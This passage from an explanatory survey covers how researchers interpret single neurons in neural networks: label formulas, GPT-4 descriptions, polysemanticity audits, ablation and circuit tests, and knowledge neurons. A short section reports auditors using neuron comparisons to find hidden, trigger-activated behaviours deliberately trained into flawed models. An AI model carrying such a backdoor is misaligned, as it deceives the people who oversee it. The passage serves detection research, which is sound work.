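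Mu and Andreas applied the method to the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18, an image network trained to recognize scenes. Network dissection had labeled unit 106 "bullring", with a score of 0.05. A formula combining ten concepts scored 0.17 and showed that the unit responds to sports grounds in general, apart from football fields. Across the layer, the average score rose from 0.059 to 0.099.

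They then examined 128 units by hand and judged that 40 of them, or 31%, responded to at least some unrelated things, while the other 88 had a meaningful theme. In 50 of the 88, the words in the formula were themselves related, for example to towers or bathrooms. Ten responded to a narrower version of a labelled concept, such as water that isn't blue. The remaining 28 had formulas such as "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", which reads like a random list. The pictures showed that this unit detects vertical rails, which had no label in the list of 1,105 concepts. A judge who saw only the words might have counted all 28 as responding to unrelated things, which would have raised the share of polysemantic units from 31% to 53%.

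La Rosa and colleagues also point out that lengthening a formula can raise its overlap score artificially, making a neuron look better explained than it is. Suppose a unit is strongly active at 100 positions, and a concept covers 100 positions, 20 of which are the same. The score is the shared area divided by the total area, 20/180, or about 0.11. A second concept covers 100 different positions and also shares 20 with the unit. Joining the two concepts with OR raises the score to 40/260, or about 0.15, even though the second concept fits the unit no better than the first and may be unrelated to it.

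In general, adding a separate concept with OR raises the score if

positions of the concept where the unit is active / positions where it is not > current score

To score 0.059, the unit needs to be active on only about 6% of the concept's area. This is still more than ten times what chance would give, because the unit's mask covers only 0.5% of all positions. The formula therefore lists things the unit does prefer, but the score cannot show whether they belong together. La Rosa and colleagues recommend using several measures at once. One hides everything in a picture except the concept and checks whether the unit's activations stay the same.

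### Written descriptions

Formulas depend on a list of labels. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, did without one. Their method has three steps:

1. Show GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, some passages with the neuron's activation on each token, and ask it for a short description.
2. Give the description, but not the activations, to a language model and ask it to guess the activation on each token of a passage.
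3. Score the description by the correlation between the guesses and the real activations.

OpenAI published descriptions and scores for every neuron in GPT-2, a 2019 language model. According to *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, the descriptions captured more than half of the variation in activation for only 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons, or 1.7%. Cammarata, who started the project, gives that figure as its most generous estimate of the share of interpretable neurons.

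A neuron may get a low score because it has no simple meaning or because GPT-4 failed to find its meaning. OpenAI reported, in a summary that AI Singapore reposted in 2024, that more capable models wrote better descriptions on average, but that GPT-4 still did worse than people. Scores also rose when GPT-4 had to think of counterexamples and revise its description. So some of the 98% of neurons without a good description probably had a meaning that nobody had found.

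An inaccurate description can also score high. Suppose a neuron activates only on "stop" when it follows "don't", but its description is "the word *stop*". In a text of 1,000 tokens, "stop" appears 20 times, ten of them after "don't". A simulator using this description marks all 20 and is wrong about half of them, but its marks still have a correlation of about 0.70 with the neuron's activity. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, warns that simulation scores favour broad descriptions in this way. It suggests an easier task called detection, in which a model only has to decide whether a whole passage activates the unit.

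*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) uses a stricter standard, under which a neuron described as representing a concept should be active on all texts that refer to the concept and on no others. Even the descriptions in which GPT-4 had most confidence had high error rates by this standard, and an additional test found little evidence that the neurons had the effects the descriptions implied.

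Descriptions also need a baseline, because Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found that dictionaries for untrained transformers scored about as well as those for trained ones.

### What a neuron adds to the output

All these methods look at what activates a neuron. Researchers can also study what it contributes when it is active. Its output vector is fixed, so they only have to interpret one vector. The easiest way is to compare it with the vectors the model uses in its last step to score possible next words. But later layers transform what an early neuron adds, so this comparison can identify the wrong words.

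The Jacobian lens corrects for the later layers. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced it to find the concepts that a model is ready to put into words. A Jacobian is a matrix of rates of change. In this case, it gives how much each coordinate of the residual stream at the end of the model moves when someone slightly changes each coordinate at an earlier layer. These rates vary from text to text, so the researchers average them over many token positions, which gives one matrix J per layer. For a neuron with output vector o, the score of a word with vector v is then

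score = v · (Jo)

For example, suppose o is (1, 0) and the model's final vectors for "cat" and "John" are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Direct comparison gives "cat" a score of 1 and "John" a score of 0. If the later layers turn (1, 0) into (0.2, 0.9) on average, the lens gives "cat" 0.2 and "John" 0.9.

An average can be inaccurate for a particular text. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some positions contribute very noisy rates that corrupt the average. Their improved version sorts activations into groups, computes a matrix for each group, mostly discards the groups that give poor readings, and filters out spurious words. Because the lens outputs words, it may give nothing useful for a neuron whose function is to adjust other neurons.

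Shone and Dunlap used the lens to study neurons in language models. Their neuron that adds "John" for both a password-cracking program and an evangelist also shows why the sign of an activation matters. Its activation is negative whenever its gate is open, so the neuron subtracts its output vector. Reading the vector without checking the sign would give the words that the neuron makes less likely.

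Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is compatible with much higher counts of unrelated triggers, because they count the "John" neuron as making one contribution even though it has at least two unrelated triggers. A neuron could also have two unrelated functions without ever contributing both concepts at once. For example, it might make words about cats more likely when its activation is positive and words about taxes more likely when it is negative.

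### The audits of autumn 2026

Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits that about 90% of the neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job. Such a pole may also have minor related uses, which he calls offshoots. He thinks roughly 7% of poles have two related jobs, and he doesn't yet understand the other 2 to 4%. In smaller samples that he examined more closely, about 97% of poles were not arbitrary mixtures when he considered only strong activations.

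His scheme has no category for poles with two unrelated jobs, so any such poles are presumably among those he doesn't understand. Counting poles instead of whole neurons also makes neurons look simpler. If 90% of poles have one main job and a neuron's two poles are independent, about 81% of neurons have one main job at each pole. Those two jobs may be unrelated.

The 90% that Cammarata contrasts with the 1.7% from 2023 comes from a different model and a different test. Bills and colleagues tested whether a description by GPT-4 predicted most of the variation in a neuron's activation, which is a much stricter requirement than having one main function. The gap between the figures therefore doesn't show how much less the neurons of newer networks mix unrelated things, or how much earlier researchers overlooked.

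Tigges and colleagues counted modes, which are groups of a neuron's strong activations with similar causes and effects in the network. They report that most neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B have either one mode or one that matters far more than the rest. The other neurons have only a few. In earlier work, *PURE* (Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues, 2024) used circuits to split a polysemantic neuron into several "virtual" neurons, each with a single meaning.

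The detection test, which used random text for comparison, had an accuracy of 95%, but the descriptions would be less reliable in ordinary use than that figure suggests. Suppose that a neuron is strongly active in one passage in a thousand, and that the judging model errs on 5% of both active and inactive passages. In 10,000 passages, the model would flag nine or ten of the ten active ones and about 500 inactive ones. Only about 2% of the flagged passages would strongly activate the neuron. The description would still be useful, because passages picked at random would be right only 0.1% of the time.

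In the simulation test, a model used the description to predict the neuron's activation token by token in the strong range. The researchers removed the neuron, put the predicted activations in its place, and found that this repaired 73% of the damage they estimated could be repaired. This test is more meaningful than correlation because it gives more weight to errors that matter to the model's output. But it favours strong activations, so a description could score well without covering the weak ones. Tigges and colleagues report that neurons have most of their influence above the 97th percentile of activation and below the 3rd, which partly justifies concentrating on this range.

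The router in the model they studied could also make neurons look more selective than they are, because it decides which tokens each expert's neurons receive. If a router sent only medical words to one expert, a neuron there that responded to everything would look like a neuron for medicine. inneratom-ai tested this in two other models with experts by grouping tokens with a simple clustering program instead of the router. Neurons looked almost as selective on these groups, so in those models much of the selectivity came from the sorting. The effect may be smaller in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is. The effect cannot explain Cammarata's 90%, because Qwen3-32B has no router. inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study to test that figure.

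In *NeuronScope* (2026), AI agents break a neuron's triggers into simple conditions and group the conditions by similarity of meaning. A version of the method without its refinement step gave a very different count, about five groups per neuron in one layer of Llama 3.1 8B. In one of the paper's examples, a neuron responds both to causation and to certain uses of prepositions. The method counts these as separate meanings, but Cammarata might call them a main job and an offshoot.

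| Study | What it counts | Activations included | When things count as related | Judge | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mu and Andreas | Units with unrelated triggers | Top 0.5% | They share a visible theme | The researchers | ResNet-18 |
| Bolukbasi and colleagues | Patterns per coordinate | Top ten sentences in each collection | Annotators' notes mean the same | The researchers | BERT |
| Bills and colleagues | Neurons with an accurate description | Every token in the test passages | One short description predicts them | GPT-4 | GPT-2 |
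| *NeuronScope* | Groups of triggers per neuron | Examples that activate the neuron | Their descriptions have similar meanings | AI agents | Llama 3.1 8B and others |
| Cammarata | Main jobs per neuron pole | Mainly strong ones | A person can see how they belong together | Cammarata and colleagues | Qwen3-32B |
| Tigges and colleagues | Modes per neuron | Mainly the top and bottom 3% | They have similar causes and effects in the network | Circuit tracing and AI agents | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B |
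| Shone and Dunlap | Occasions when a neuron adds two unrelated concepts | Sampled cases | The added words belong to one concept | Jacobian lens, with causal checks | Llama 3.1 8B for the "John" neuron |

A count of a neuron's meanings is more convincing if those meanings help with a separate task. In their companion post, Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by what activates them and what they add, and used them to detect harmful text without further training. These neurons generally did better than searching for keywords or similar text, though usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. The meanings Shone and Dunlap had assigned to the neurons were therefore accurate enough to be useful.

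### One neuron, three verdicts

Cammarata's *Titanic* neuron is also active on text about other voyages and steam engines, and just before the word "boat". The invented numbers below illustrate how much our conclusion about such a neuron depends on the method. Suppose the neuron is active on 300 tokens in a sample of text, and its output vector favours "boat" and "ship".

| Text | Tokens | Activation | Tokens × activation |
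|---|---|---|---|
| The *Titanic* | 20 | 10 | 200 |
| Other sea voyages | 60 | 4 | 240 |
| Steam engines of the period | 100 | 2 | 200 |
| "gravy", before "boat" | 60 | 3 | 180 |
| "in the same", before "boat" | 60 | 3 | 180 |

A researcher who looks only at the strongest examples, those with activations above half the maximum, sees 20 tokens, all about the *Titanic*. At this threshold, the neuron has one fairly narrow meaning.

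If a researcher includes every activation and sorts the texts by subject, ships and steam engines might form one group, gravy a second, and being in the same situation as someone else a third. By this count, the neuron has three unrelated meanings, and the largest accounts for only 60% of the tokens. If steam engines count separately from ships, there are four.

A researcher can measure the neuron's contribution to the output by weighting each token by its activation and looking at the added words. By this measure, "boat" or "ship" suits every kind of text except the one about steam engines. These cases make up 800 of 1,000, or 80%, so the neuron has one main function and a smaller, related one.

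None of these researchers is wrong about the neuron's activations, but which verdict is most useful depends on the purpose. The strongest examples are enough for someone who sees the neuron at 10 and wants to know what the model is representing, but anyone planning to delete the neuron has to consider all 300 tokens.

### Whose concepts count

A neuron's activations, output vector and connections are matters of fact, but it is less clear whether there is also a fact about how many concepts the neuron represents. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), lists the "ontology question" among its open problems, under the heading of interpretation versus truth.

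Tigges and colleagues think that whether a neuron is labeled "monosemantic" or "polysemantic" can depend on what people count as a single concept. This varies even in everyday language. French uses *savoir* for knowing a fact and *connaître* for knowing a person, while English uses "know" for both. An English speaker might say that a neuron active for both has one meaning, while a French speaker might say it has two. Cammarata mentions a similar choice, whether to count closely related idioms in two languages as one thing, but doesn't think much depends on it.

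Similarity alone cannot settle such cases. Children, pets and photo albums don't look alike, but they belong together for someone deciding what to save from a fire. Tigges and colleagues cite the psychologists Gregory Murphy and Douglas Medin to support the related point that responses may seem unrelated until someone understands the computation behind them. For example, the cradles, buses and fire escapes that activated the vertical-rail detector seemed unrelated until a person looked at the pictures and thought of rails.

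But people also find themes where there are none. Bolukbasi and colleagues included 29 sets of ten sentences drawn at random, and in 15 of them at least one of the two annotators saw a pattern. An auditor who hopes that a neuron's triggers are related could easily do the same. One safeguard would be to mix examples from two different neurons, present them to a judge as if they came from one, and count how often the judge finds a common theme.

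Another way to check whether a theme is real would be to hold back some of the triggers and see whether a description based on the rest predicts them. Someone who saw only "gravy" and "in the same" might guess that the imaginary neuron predicts the word "boat". That guess would be right about many sea voyages but wrong about steam engines. A list such as "gravy or idioms" would predict nothing new. On this view, a neuron has one concept to the extent that one idea predicts where it will be active. Whether a neuron has one concept is then partly a factual question, though the answer still depends on which ideas the judge can think of.

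Two triggers can also be grouped by whether the network treats them alike, regardless of people's concepts. If later neurons respond to the signal in the same way for both, the network has grouped them, even if no one has a word for the group. This is close to what Tigges and colleagues do with modes. For the "John" neuron, the program and the evangelist are two concepts to a person, and different neurons may well activate it in the two cases. Grouping by causes would then give two modes, while grouping by effects might give one, since the model has to produce the same word both times.

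## Whether changing a neuron changes the matching behaviour

The test for whether a neuron matches a concept has two parts. The first is what activates the neuron, and the second, causal part is whether removing or changing the neuron alters how the network handles that concept and nothing else.

### Selective units in image classifiers

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measured how selective the units in three image classifiers were, and then removed the units one at a time. Their measure was

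selectivity = (a − r) / (a + r)

where a is the unit's average activation on the class that activates it most, and r is its average activation on all the other classes. A unit that is active for only one class scores 1, and a unit that is equally active for all of them scores 0.

Morcos and colleagues found that removing selective units generally did no more damage than removing others. In a network that reads handwritten digits, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was 0.095. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, it was −0.428, so removing a selective unit tended to do less damage. Most of that negative correlation came from the early layers. In a 50-layer network trained on photographs, selective units were no more important than the rest. Morcos and colleagues suggested that highly selective units might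 even harm a network, and that studying them might mislead researchers.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, measured how removing a unit affected accuracy on each class. In an AlexNet trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene, they removed a unit that was active on beds. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. Removing a unit for waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points.

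The two results are compatible because overall accuracy is an average over the classes. A loss of 50 points in one class out of 365 lowers the average by only 0.14 points. If removing another unit lowers accuracy by one point in every class, the average falls by one point, so that unit looks seven times as important, although no particular concept depends on it. Zhou and colleagues confirmed that selectivity predicts the loss in overall accuracy poorly, but found that it predicts the largest loss in any single class much better.

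Zhou and colleagues saw large losses in some of the 365 classes but only slight gains in others. Chance probably doesn't explain this pattern. Almost any change to the network will make a few classes do worse by chance, but large gains should then be about as common as large losses. The classes with the largest losses also matched the pictures that activated the unit.

Accuracy on a class usually depended on several units. When Zhou and colleagues removed the five units that mattered most to a class, its accuracy fell by about 28 points on average, and when they removed ten, it fell by more than 40. Removing randomly chosen units made almost no difference. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) reports only a weak correlation, with a magnitude of about 0.22, between a unit's selectivity and the largest drop in accuracy that removing it caused in any class. Some highly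 selective units were critical for one class, but many were unimportant.

A neuron can also match a concept and still have low class selectivity. Six of the ten classes in CIFAR-10 are animals. A perfect animal detector, with an activation of 5 on every animal and 0 on everything else, would have an a of 5, an r of about 2.8 and a selectivity of only 0.29. Morcos and colleagues acknowledged that they had tested selectivity for classes and not for features in general.

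### Why removing one unit can mislead

Removing one unit may do little harm if other units can do the same job, and Morcos and colleagues found signs that this is common in networks that work well. As more units were removed, networks that had memorized pictures with randomly shuffled labels lost accuracy faster than networks trained on correct labels. Among 200 networks of the same design trained on CIFAR-10, the five that did best on new pictures also withstood the loss of units better than the five that did worst. A small effect from removing one unit is therefore weak evidence that the unit does nothing.

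Ablation also tests only networks that have finished training, so it can't show whether they needed to develop selective units. In *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020), Leavitt and Morcos investigated this by penalizing selectivity during training. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) summarizes the results as showing that networks don't need selective units and that learning them sometimes impairs performance. But a trained network may still depend on its bed unit, even if it could have learned to do without one.

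The value that replaces the activation matters too. The average is often a safer replacement than zero, but it did more damage in the convolutional networks of Morcos and colleagues, probably because ReLU units are often at zero. If a unit's activation is 10 on 5% of pictures and 0 on the rest, its average is 0.5, a value it never takes. Setting the activation to 0 changes it on only 5% of the pictures, while setting it to 0.5 changes it on all of them.

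### Faithful and complete circuits

In language models, researchers now usually test groups of neurons. Arora and colleagues did this for verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, using pairs of sentences that differ in whether the subject is singular or plural. They tested four sentence types. In some, the verb directly follows the subject, as in "The parents are", and in others, words come between them, as in "The secretaries near the cars have". For each type, they used 300 pairs to choose neurons and 40 other pairs to test the choice.

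Their measure m is how much higher the model scores the correct verb form than the wrong one. They define two quantities for a set of neurons that they propose as the circuit:

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(none)) / (m(model) − m(none))

completeness = (m(rest) − m(none)) / (m(model) − m(none))

Here m(model) comes from the unchanged model, and m(circuit) comes from the model with every neuron outside the circuit set to its average. For m(rest), only the neurons in the circuit are set to their averages, and for m(none), all the neurons are. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0.

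Suppose m is 5 for the whole model and 1 when every neuron is set to its average value. If m is 4.8 for the circuit alone, the circuit's faithfulness is (4.8 − 1)/(5 − 1), or 0.95. If m is 1.2 for the model without the circuit, completeness is (1.2 − 1)/(5 − 1), or 0.05.

Completeness shows whether a circuit leaves out backup neurons. Suppose either of two neurons can raise m to 5 on its own. A circuit with just one of them has a faithfulness of 1, but the model still reaches 5 without that neuron, so the circuit's completeness is also 1. Completeness falls to 0 only when the circuit includes both neurons.

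### How the 200 neurons were found

Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 MLP neurons, and Arora and colleagues count a neuron separately at each token. They couldn't remove every combination, so they estimated each neuron's effect as

(v − v′) × slope

where v is the neuron's activation on the original sentence, v′ is its activation on the other sentence of the pair, and the slope is how fast m changes with the activation. If the activation falls from 3 to 0.5 when "parents" becomes "parent", and each unit of activation adds 0.2 to m, the estimated effect is 0.5. They then kept the neurons with the largest estimates.

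A nonlinear model has different slopes at different activations. One common method, integrated gradients, averages the slope over several steps between v′ and v. A newer one, RelP, needs only a single calculation, because it treats the nonlinear parts of the model as fixed multipliers while it computes the slopes. A gated neuron then becomes a constant times a product of two inputs, p and q. Multiplying each input by its slope and adding the results gives

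p × q + q × p = 2pq

which is twice the product. RelP therefore halves the slopes at each gated neuron, so that contributions add up to the actual output.

Circuits made of coordinates of the layers' outputs need to be about 100 times larger than circuits made of neurons. The coordinates with large effects were mostly in the last two layers, while the neurons with large effects were spread fairly evenly over the model's depth. With integrated gradients, neuron circuits still had to be somewhat larger than circuits made of features from sparse autoencoders. With RelP, that gap closed, and about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. Neurons were also competitive with autoencoder features in two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters.

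These 200 neurons don't produce the verb by themselves. The attention layers still work, and the averages that replace the other neurons can preserve information the test sentences have in common, such as that a verb comes next. The circuit mainly has to carry the information that differs between the sentences, which is whether the subject is singular or plural.

Many of the neurons seem to represent grammatical number. In a larger circuit of 500 neurons for one type of sentence, Arora and colleagues found middle-layer neurons that respond to the subject noun's number, and late-layer neurons that represent the verb's number just before the model predicts the verb. One neuron in layer 17 is active on plural nouns in several languages. Its automated description was about words for qualities or categories, so someone relying on descriptions could have missed its role.

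### Dallas, Texas, Austin

To test intermediate steps, Arora and colleagues used a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained to follow instructions and asked it 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" To answer, the model has to get from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin.

For the Dallas question, they first excluded 12 neurons that appeared in every dataset and at many positions, since such neurons reveal little about a particular task. They then traced 257 neurons whose estimated effects were above a threshold, chose 23 of these with especially meaningful descriptions, and sorted them into six groups. They multiplied each group's activations by a number between −4 and 4 and recorded the model's new answer.

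| Group | Neurons | Examples of what the neurons respond to | Effect on the top answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 6 | "capital" in English or several languages; Washington, D.C. | Changed |
| State | 6 | "state" in English or several languages; statehood | Unchanged |
| Dallas | 2 | Mainly Houston; various places in Texas | Changed |
| Texas | 2 | Texas | Capitals of other states |
| Say a capital | 4 | Phrases about capitals | Changed |
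| Say Austin | 3 | Words ending in "un", for one of them | Changed |

Arora and colleagues report that the changes fitted the roles they had given the groups. The result for Texas is the most informative. With those two neurons suppressed, the model still named a state capital, but for the wrong state. It lost the step of identifying the state and kept the step of naming a capital, as the causal half of the test requires.

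The group names are imprecise, however. One of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston, so the group is closer to "cities in Texas" than to Dallas. The "state" group failed the test, at least on this question. The researchers also chose the 23 neurons because their descriptions made sense, but 234 others affected the answer too. Steering groups of the same size from those 234 would help show how much the meaningful descriptions matter.

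They tested one neuron more widely, the one with the largest effect in the "say a capital" group. Its description concerns the word "is" in statements about state capitals. Changing this neuron alone switched the model's top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas", for most of the 50 questions. A single neuron can therefore be crucial to a step that occurs in many questions, even though the whole answer depends on hundreds of neurons.

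### Strong pushes to single neurons

In a much larger set of single-neuron experiments, the website *Neuron Persona Library* pushed each of the 442,368 MLP neurons of Qwen3-8B up and down, one at a time, and asked the model "Who are you?" In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, or about 3.9%, the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI. With one neuron in layer 7 pushed up, the model said it was a smallpox virus.

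The pushes were far from ordinary activity, though. At the highest setting, the added vector was 1.25 times as long as a typical vector in the residual stream. If the two vectors are at right angles, the pushed neuron's direction accounts for about 61% of the squared length of their sum. Under strong pushes, a third of the replies changed when the model processed the questions in different batches, although 536 of 580 clear personas reappeared in repeated runs.

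These experiments show that one neuron's output vector can change the model's behaviour if it is strong enough, but not that the neuron plays this role in normal use. Hewitt's experiments with several strengths demonstrated that a strong intervention may not have the same kind of effect as a weak one. The 3.9% is also hard to interpret without a comparison to a random vector of the same length, which might produce strange identities too.

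### Neurons against learned directions

Neurons can be useful even if they are imperfect units, but researchers have less reason to study them if something better is available. The main alternatives are supervised directions and features from sparse autoencoders. Researchers compute a supervised direction from labelled examples, for instance by subtracting a model's average activations on neutral texts from its average activations on angry ones.

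The agreement test, in which neurons matched autoencoder features, favoured autoencoders in one respect, because their circuits could include the part of the activations that the autoencoder had failed to reconstruct. This error term can help a circuit reproduce the model's behaviour, but nobody can interpret it. Small circuits are also useful only if people can understand their units, and faithfulness and completeness don't measure that.

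Two benchmarks from 2025 were meant to make such comparisons more systematic. One test in the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) measures how well a method finds the parts of a model that matter for a task. The score is the distance between a circuit's faithfulness and the ideal value of 1, averaged over circuits of many sizes. Arora and colleagues report that RelP scored 0.08 on Llama 3.1, as did the best earlier method, while choosing parts at random scored 0.74. The parts in this test were attention heads and whole MLP layers, so the result supports RelP as a way of ranking parts but doesn't show whether neurons are better than learned features.

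On the other benchmark, AxBench, which compares ways of steering models, even simple baselines did better than sparse autoencoders. Arora and colleagues cite AxBench among the evidence that supervised methods often beat dictionaries. So a dictionary may offer little advantage when someone already knows which concept to look for and has labelled examples. A dictionary or a list of neurons is more useful when nobody has thought of the concept yet.

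Shone and Dunlap ran a more practical test in November 2026, comparing neurons with trained methods for steering a model and detecting harmful text. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons. Steering with the neurons' output vectors changed a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did, but neurons were usually worse than trained classifiers at detecting harmful text. One possible reason is that a detector must cover every form that harmful text can take, while a steering vector only has to produce one kind of effect.

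Examining neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that researchers had deliberately made flawed. Some of these models misbehaved only after a trigger, and others had picked up a trait from training data that seemed unrelated to it. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron with the same neuron before the extra training, and found that the training reused functions the neurons already had. This comparison is easy with neurons because both models have the same ones, whereas an autoencoder trained on the original model may fit the altered model less well.

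Learned features still need causal tests because, as with neurons, a description can fit a feature's activity without showing how the feature affects the output. A post on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes ten groups of three to five features with similar descriptions. In each group, only one feature changed the answer to a given question. For a question about the colour of a sapphire, the group contained three features that all appeared to concern blue. The researchers picked these groups because they were difficult, so the results don't show how often descriptions mislead.

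There is also some evidence that units chosen for their effects can match human concepts. *ExpertLens* (Fedzechkina and colleagues, 2026) compared features from a steering method with how people organize concepts, as inferred from their behaviour. These features matched the human data about as closely as people matched one another, and more closely than autoencoder features did.

### How many neurons a prediction needs

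A behaviour can also depend on far more neurons than anyone could examine individually. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) reports that overwriting the activations of about 5% of the neurons in several language models restored over 90% of the models' safety performance, measured with prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, without affecting their general ability. In a model with as many neurons as Qwen3-8B, 5% would be about 22,000.

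Most of the neurons that mattered for safety also mattered for helpfulness, but safety and helpfulness required different activation patterns. Removing these neurons to study safety would therefore also interfere with helpfulness. The experiment supports a causal role for the neurons as a group, but it gives little reason to call any one of them a "safety neuron", meaning one that represents safety alone.

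Researchers estimate how many neurons a model needs for its predictions in general by removing the weakest activations on each token. Tigges and colleagues removed 92.2% of expert activations in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B this way, and the loss rose by 2.9%. For a model whose loss is 2, that rise would lower the probability it gives to the correct next token by about 6% on average (a geometric average).

That average could hide larger damage to particular abilities, much as AlexNet's overall accuracy hid the damage to its recognition of waterfalls. Most tokens in ordinary text are fairly easy to predict, so if the weak activations were essential only for, say, long calculations, removing them might barely affect the average. Testing skills separately would show whether this happens.

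inneratom-ai asked how the number of necessary neurons changes with a model's size. The study covered 23 models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters, and found the smallest share of neurons that each model could keep on every token without its loss rising by more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, this share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

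The other three families of dense models, which have no separate experts, showed the same pattern. The last column of the table gives each family's average rise per doubling in model size, because the families cover very different size ranges.

| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Total rise | Rise per doubling in size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times | About 1.6 times |
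| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times | About 1.5 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times | About 1.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times | About 1.2 times |

The number of neurons grows in every family, though more slowly than the model does. Part of the growth may come from how the test sets its limit. Larger models usually start with a lower loss, so 2.9% of it is a smaller amount. The limit is 0.087 for a model with a loss of 3 and 0.058 for one with a loss of 2.

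The figures probably also overestimate how many neurons a model needs. Ranking neurons by activation strength ignores the length of their output vectors and whether later layers use those vectors. Choosing neurons by their estimated effects, as in the agreement test, might keep the loss equally low with fewer neurons.

### What expert routing changes

These counts are harder to interpret in mixture-of-experts models. Tigges and colleagues kept 7.8% of neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, but that is a percentage of the neurons in the experts the router chose. The router had already excluded most of the layer before they removed any neurons.

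Each layer also has a shared expert that runs on every token, and Tigges and colleagues left it untouched. When inneratom-ai included it in the count, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons under their rule. Ranking all the active neurons together reduced the necessary share to 12%, well below the largest Gemma 3 model's 21.5%. Of two Granite models with experts, the larger also needed more neurons, but mostly because it has more layers.

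Routing also affects the results of removing single neurons. A neuron in an expert runs only on the tokens routed to that expert, so a test on general text may make it look unimportant. Removing the neuron also changes the residual stream slightly, which may lead a router in a later layer to choose different experts. Part of the measured effect would then come from switching experts rather than from the neuron itself. Researchers could separate the two effects by keeping the original experts when they remove the neuron.

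### Reading a whole model

The agreement circuit needs far fewer neurons (about 200) than the largest Gemma 3 model (about 286,000 per token) because it only has to preserve one choice between two verb forms in sentences with a fixed structure. The Gemma neurons have to preserve the model's predictions across ordinary text, including which topics, names and styles are likely to come next.

Reading the 286,000 neuron descriptions for a single token would take more than three days without a break, at one description per second. Many of the same neurons would presumably be active on the next token, so a reader wouldn't have to start over each time. But if nine in ten of them had one clear function, as Cammarata estimates for the neuron poles of Qwen3-32B, about 28,600 would not.

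Labels also don't show how neurons affect one another. Arora and colleagues traced connections among the 1,000 most important neurons in the agreement task, and needed roughly 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness above 80%. They consider even their smaller circuits too large for a person to interpret easily, and recommend grouping neurons automatically and improving the descriptions. For the Dallas question, reducing 257 neurons to six groups made the main steps readable but left out most of the neurons that contributed to the answer.

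## Whether single facts are stored in particular neurons

When Arora and colleagues suppressed two Texas neurons, Llama 3.1 8B named the capital of a different state. That experiment located a step in the model's reasoning, but not the fact that Austin is the capital of Texas, which must be stored in the weights. Researchers have mostly looked for such facts in the MLP layers, and some have concluded that each fact is stored in a handful of neurons.

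### Keys and values

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2021) described the MLP layer as a kind of memory in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. They wrote its output as

MLP(x) = f(k₁·x)v₁ + f(k₂·x)v₂ + …

with one term per neuron. The key k is the neuron's list of input weights, and the value v is its output vector. A neuron whose key matches text about the capital of Ireland and whose value favours "Dublin" would store that fact by itself.

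"Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories" examined a 16-layer language model with 4,096 neurons per layer. For ten random neurons in each layer, annotators read the 25 pieces of training text that activated the neuron most. They found at least one recurring pattern for every neuron, and an average of 3.6. In the lower layers, the texts often shared a last word, while in the upper layers they more often shared a topic.

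The values fitted the account less well. Geva and colleagues checked whether the word that a neuron's value scores highest was the word that followed its top text. This almost never happened in the first ten layers, and it happened about 3.5% of the time in the upper layers. That rate is far above chance for a large vocabulary, but it means that few neurons simply pair a text with its next word. In at least 68% of cases, the word that a whole layer scored highest was not the highest-scoring word for any single neuron in it. The layer's output was usually a blend of contributions from hundreds of active neurons.

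### Knowledge neurons

In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2022) looked for neurons that store particular facts. They gave BERT sentences with a missing word, such as "The capital of Ireland is ___", and estimated how much each MLP neuron contributed to the probability of the right word. They repeated this with several wordings of each fact and kept only the neurons that mattered in most of them, to exclude neurons that respond only to one phrasing.

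About four neurons per fact remained. Setting them to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. Two facts with the same relation, such as two countries' capitals, shared 1.2 of these neurons on average, and facts with different relations shared hardly any. So some of the four neurons probably had more to do with capitals in general than with Ireland.

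A drop of 29% also leaves the correct answer with most of its probability. If BERT gave "Dublin" a probability of 0.9 before, it would give it about 0.64 afterwards. Dai and colleagues tried to replace facts by changing the neurons' output vectors and succeeded about a third of the time.

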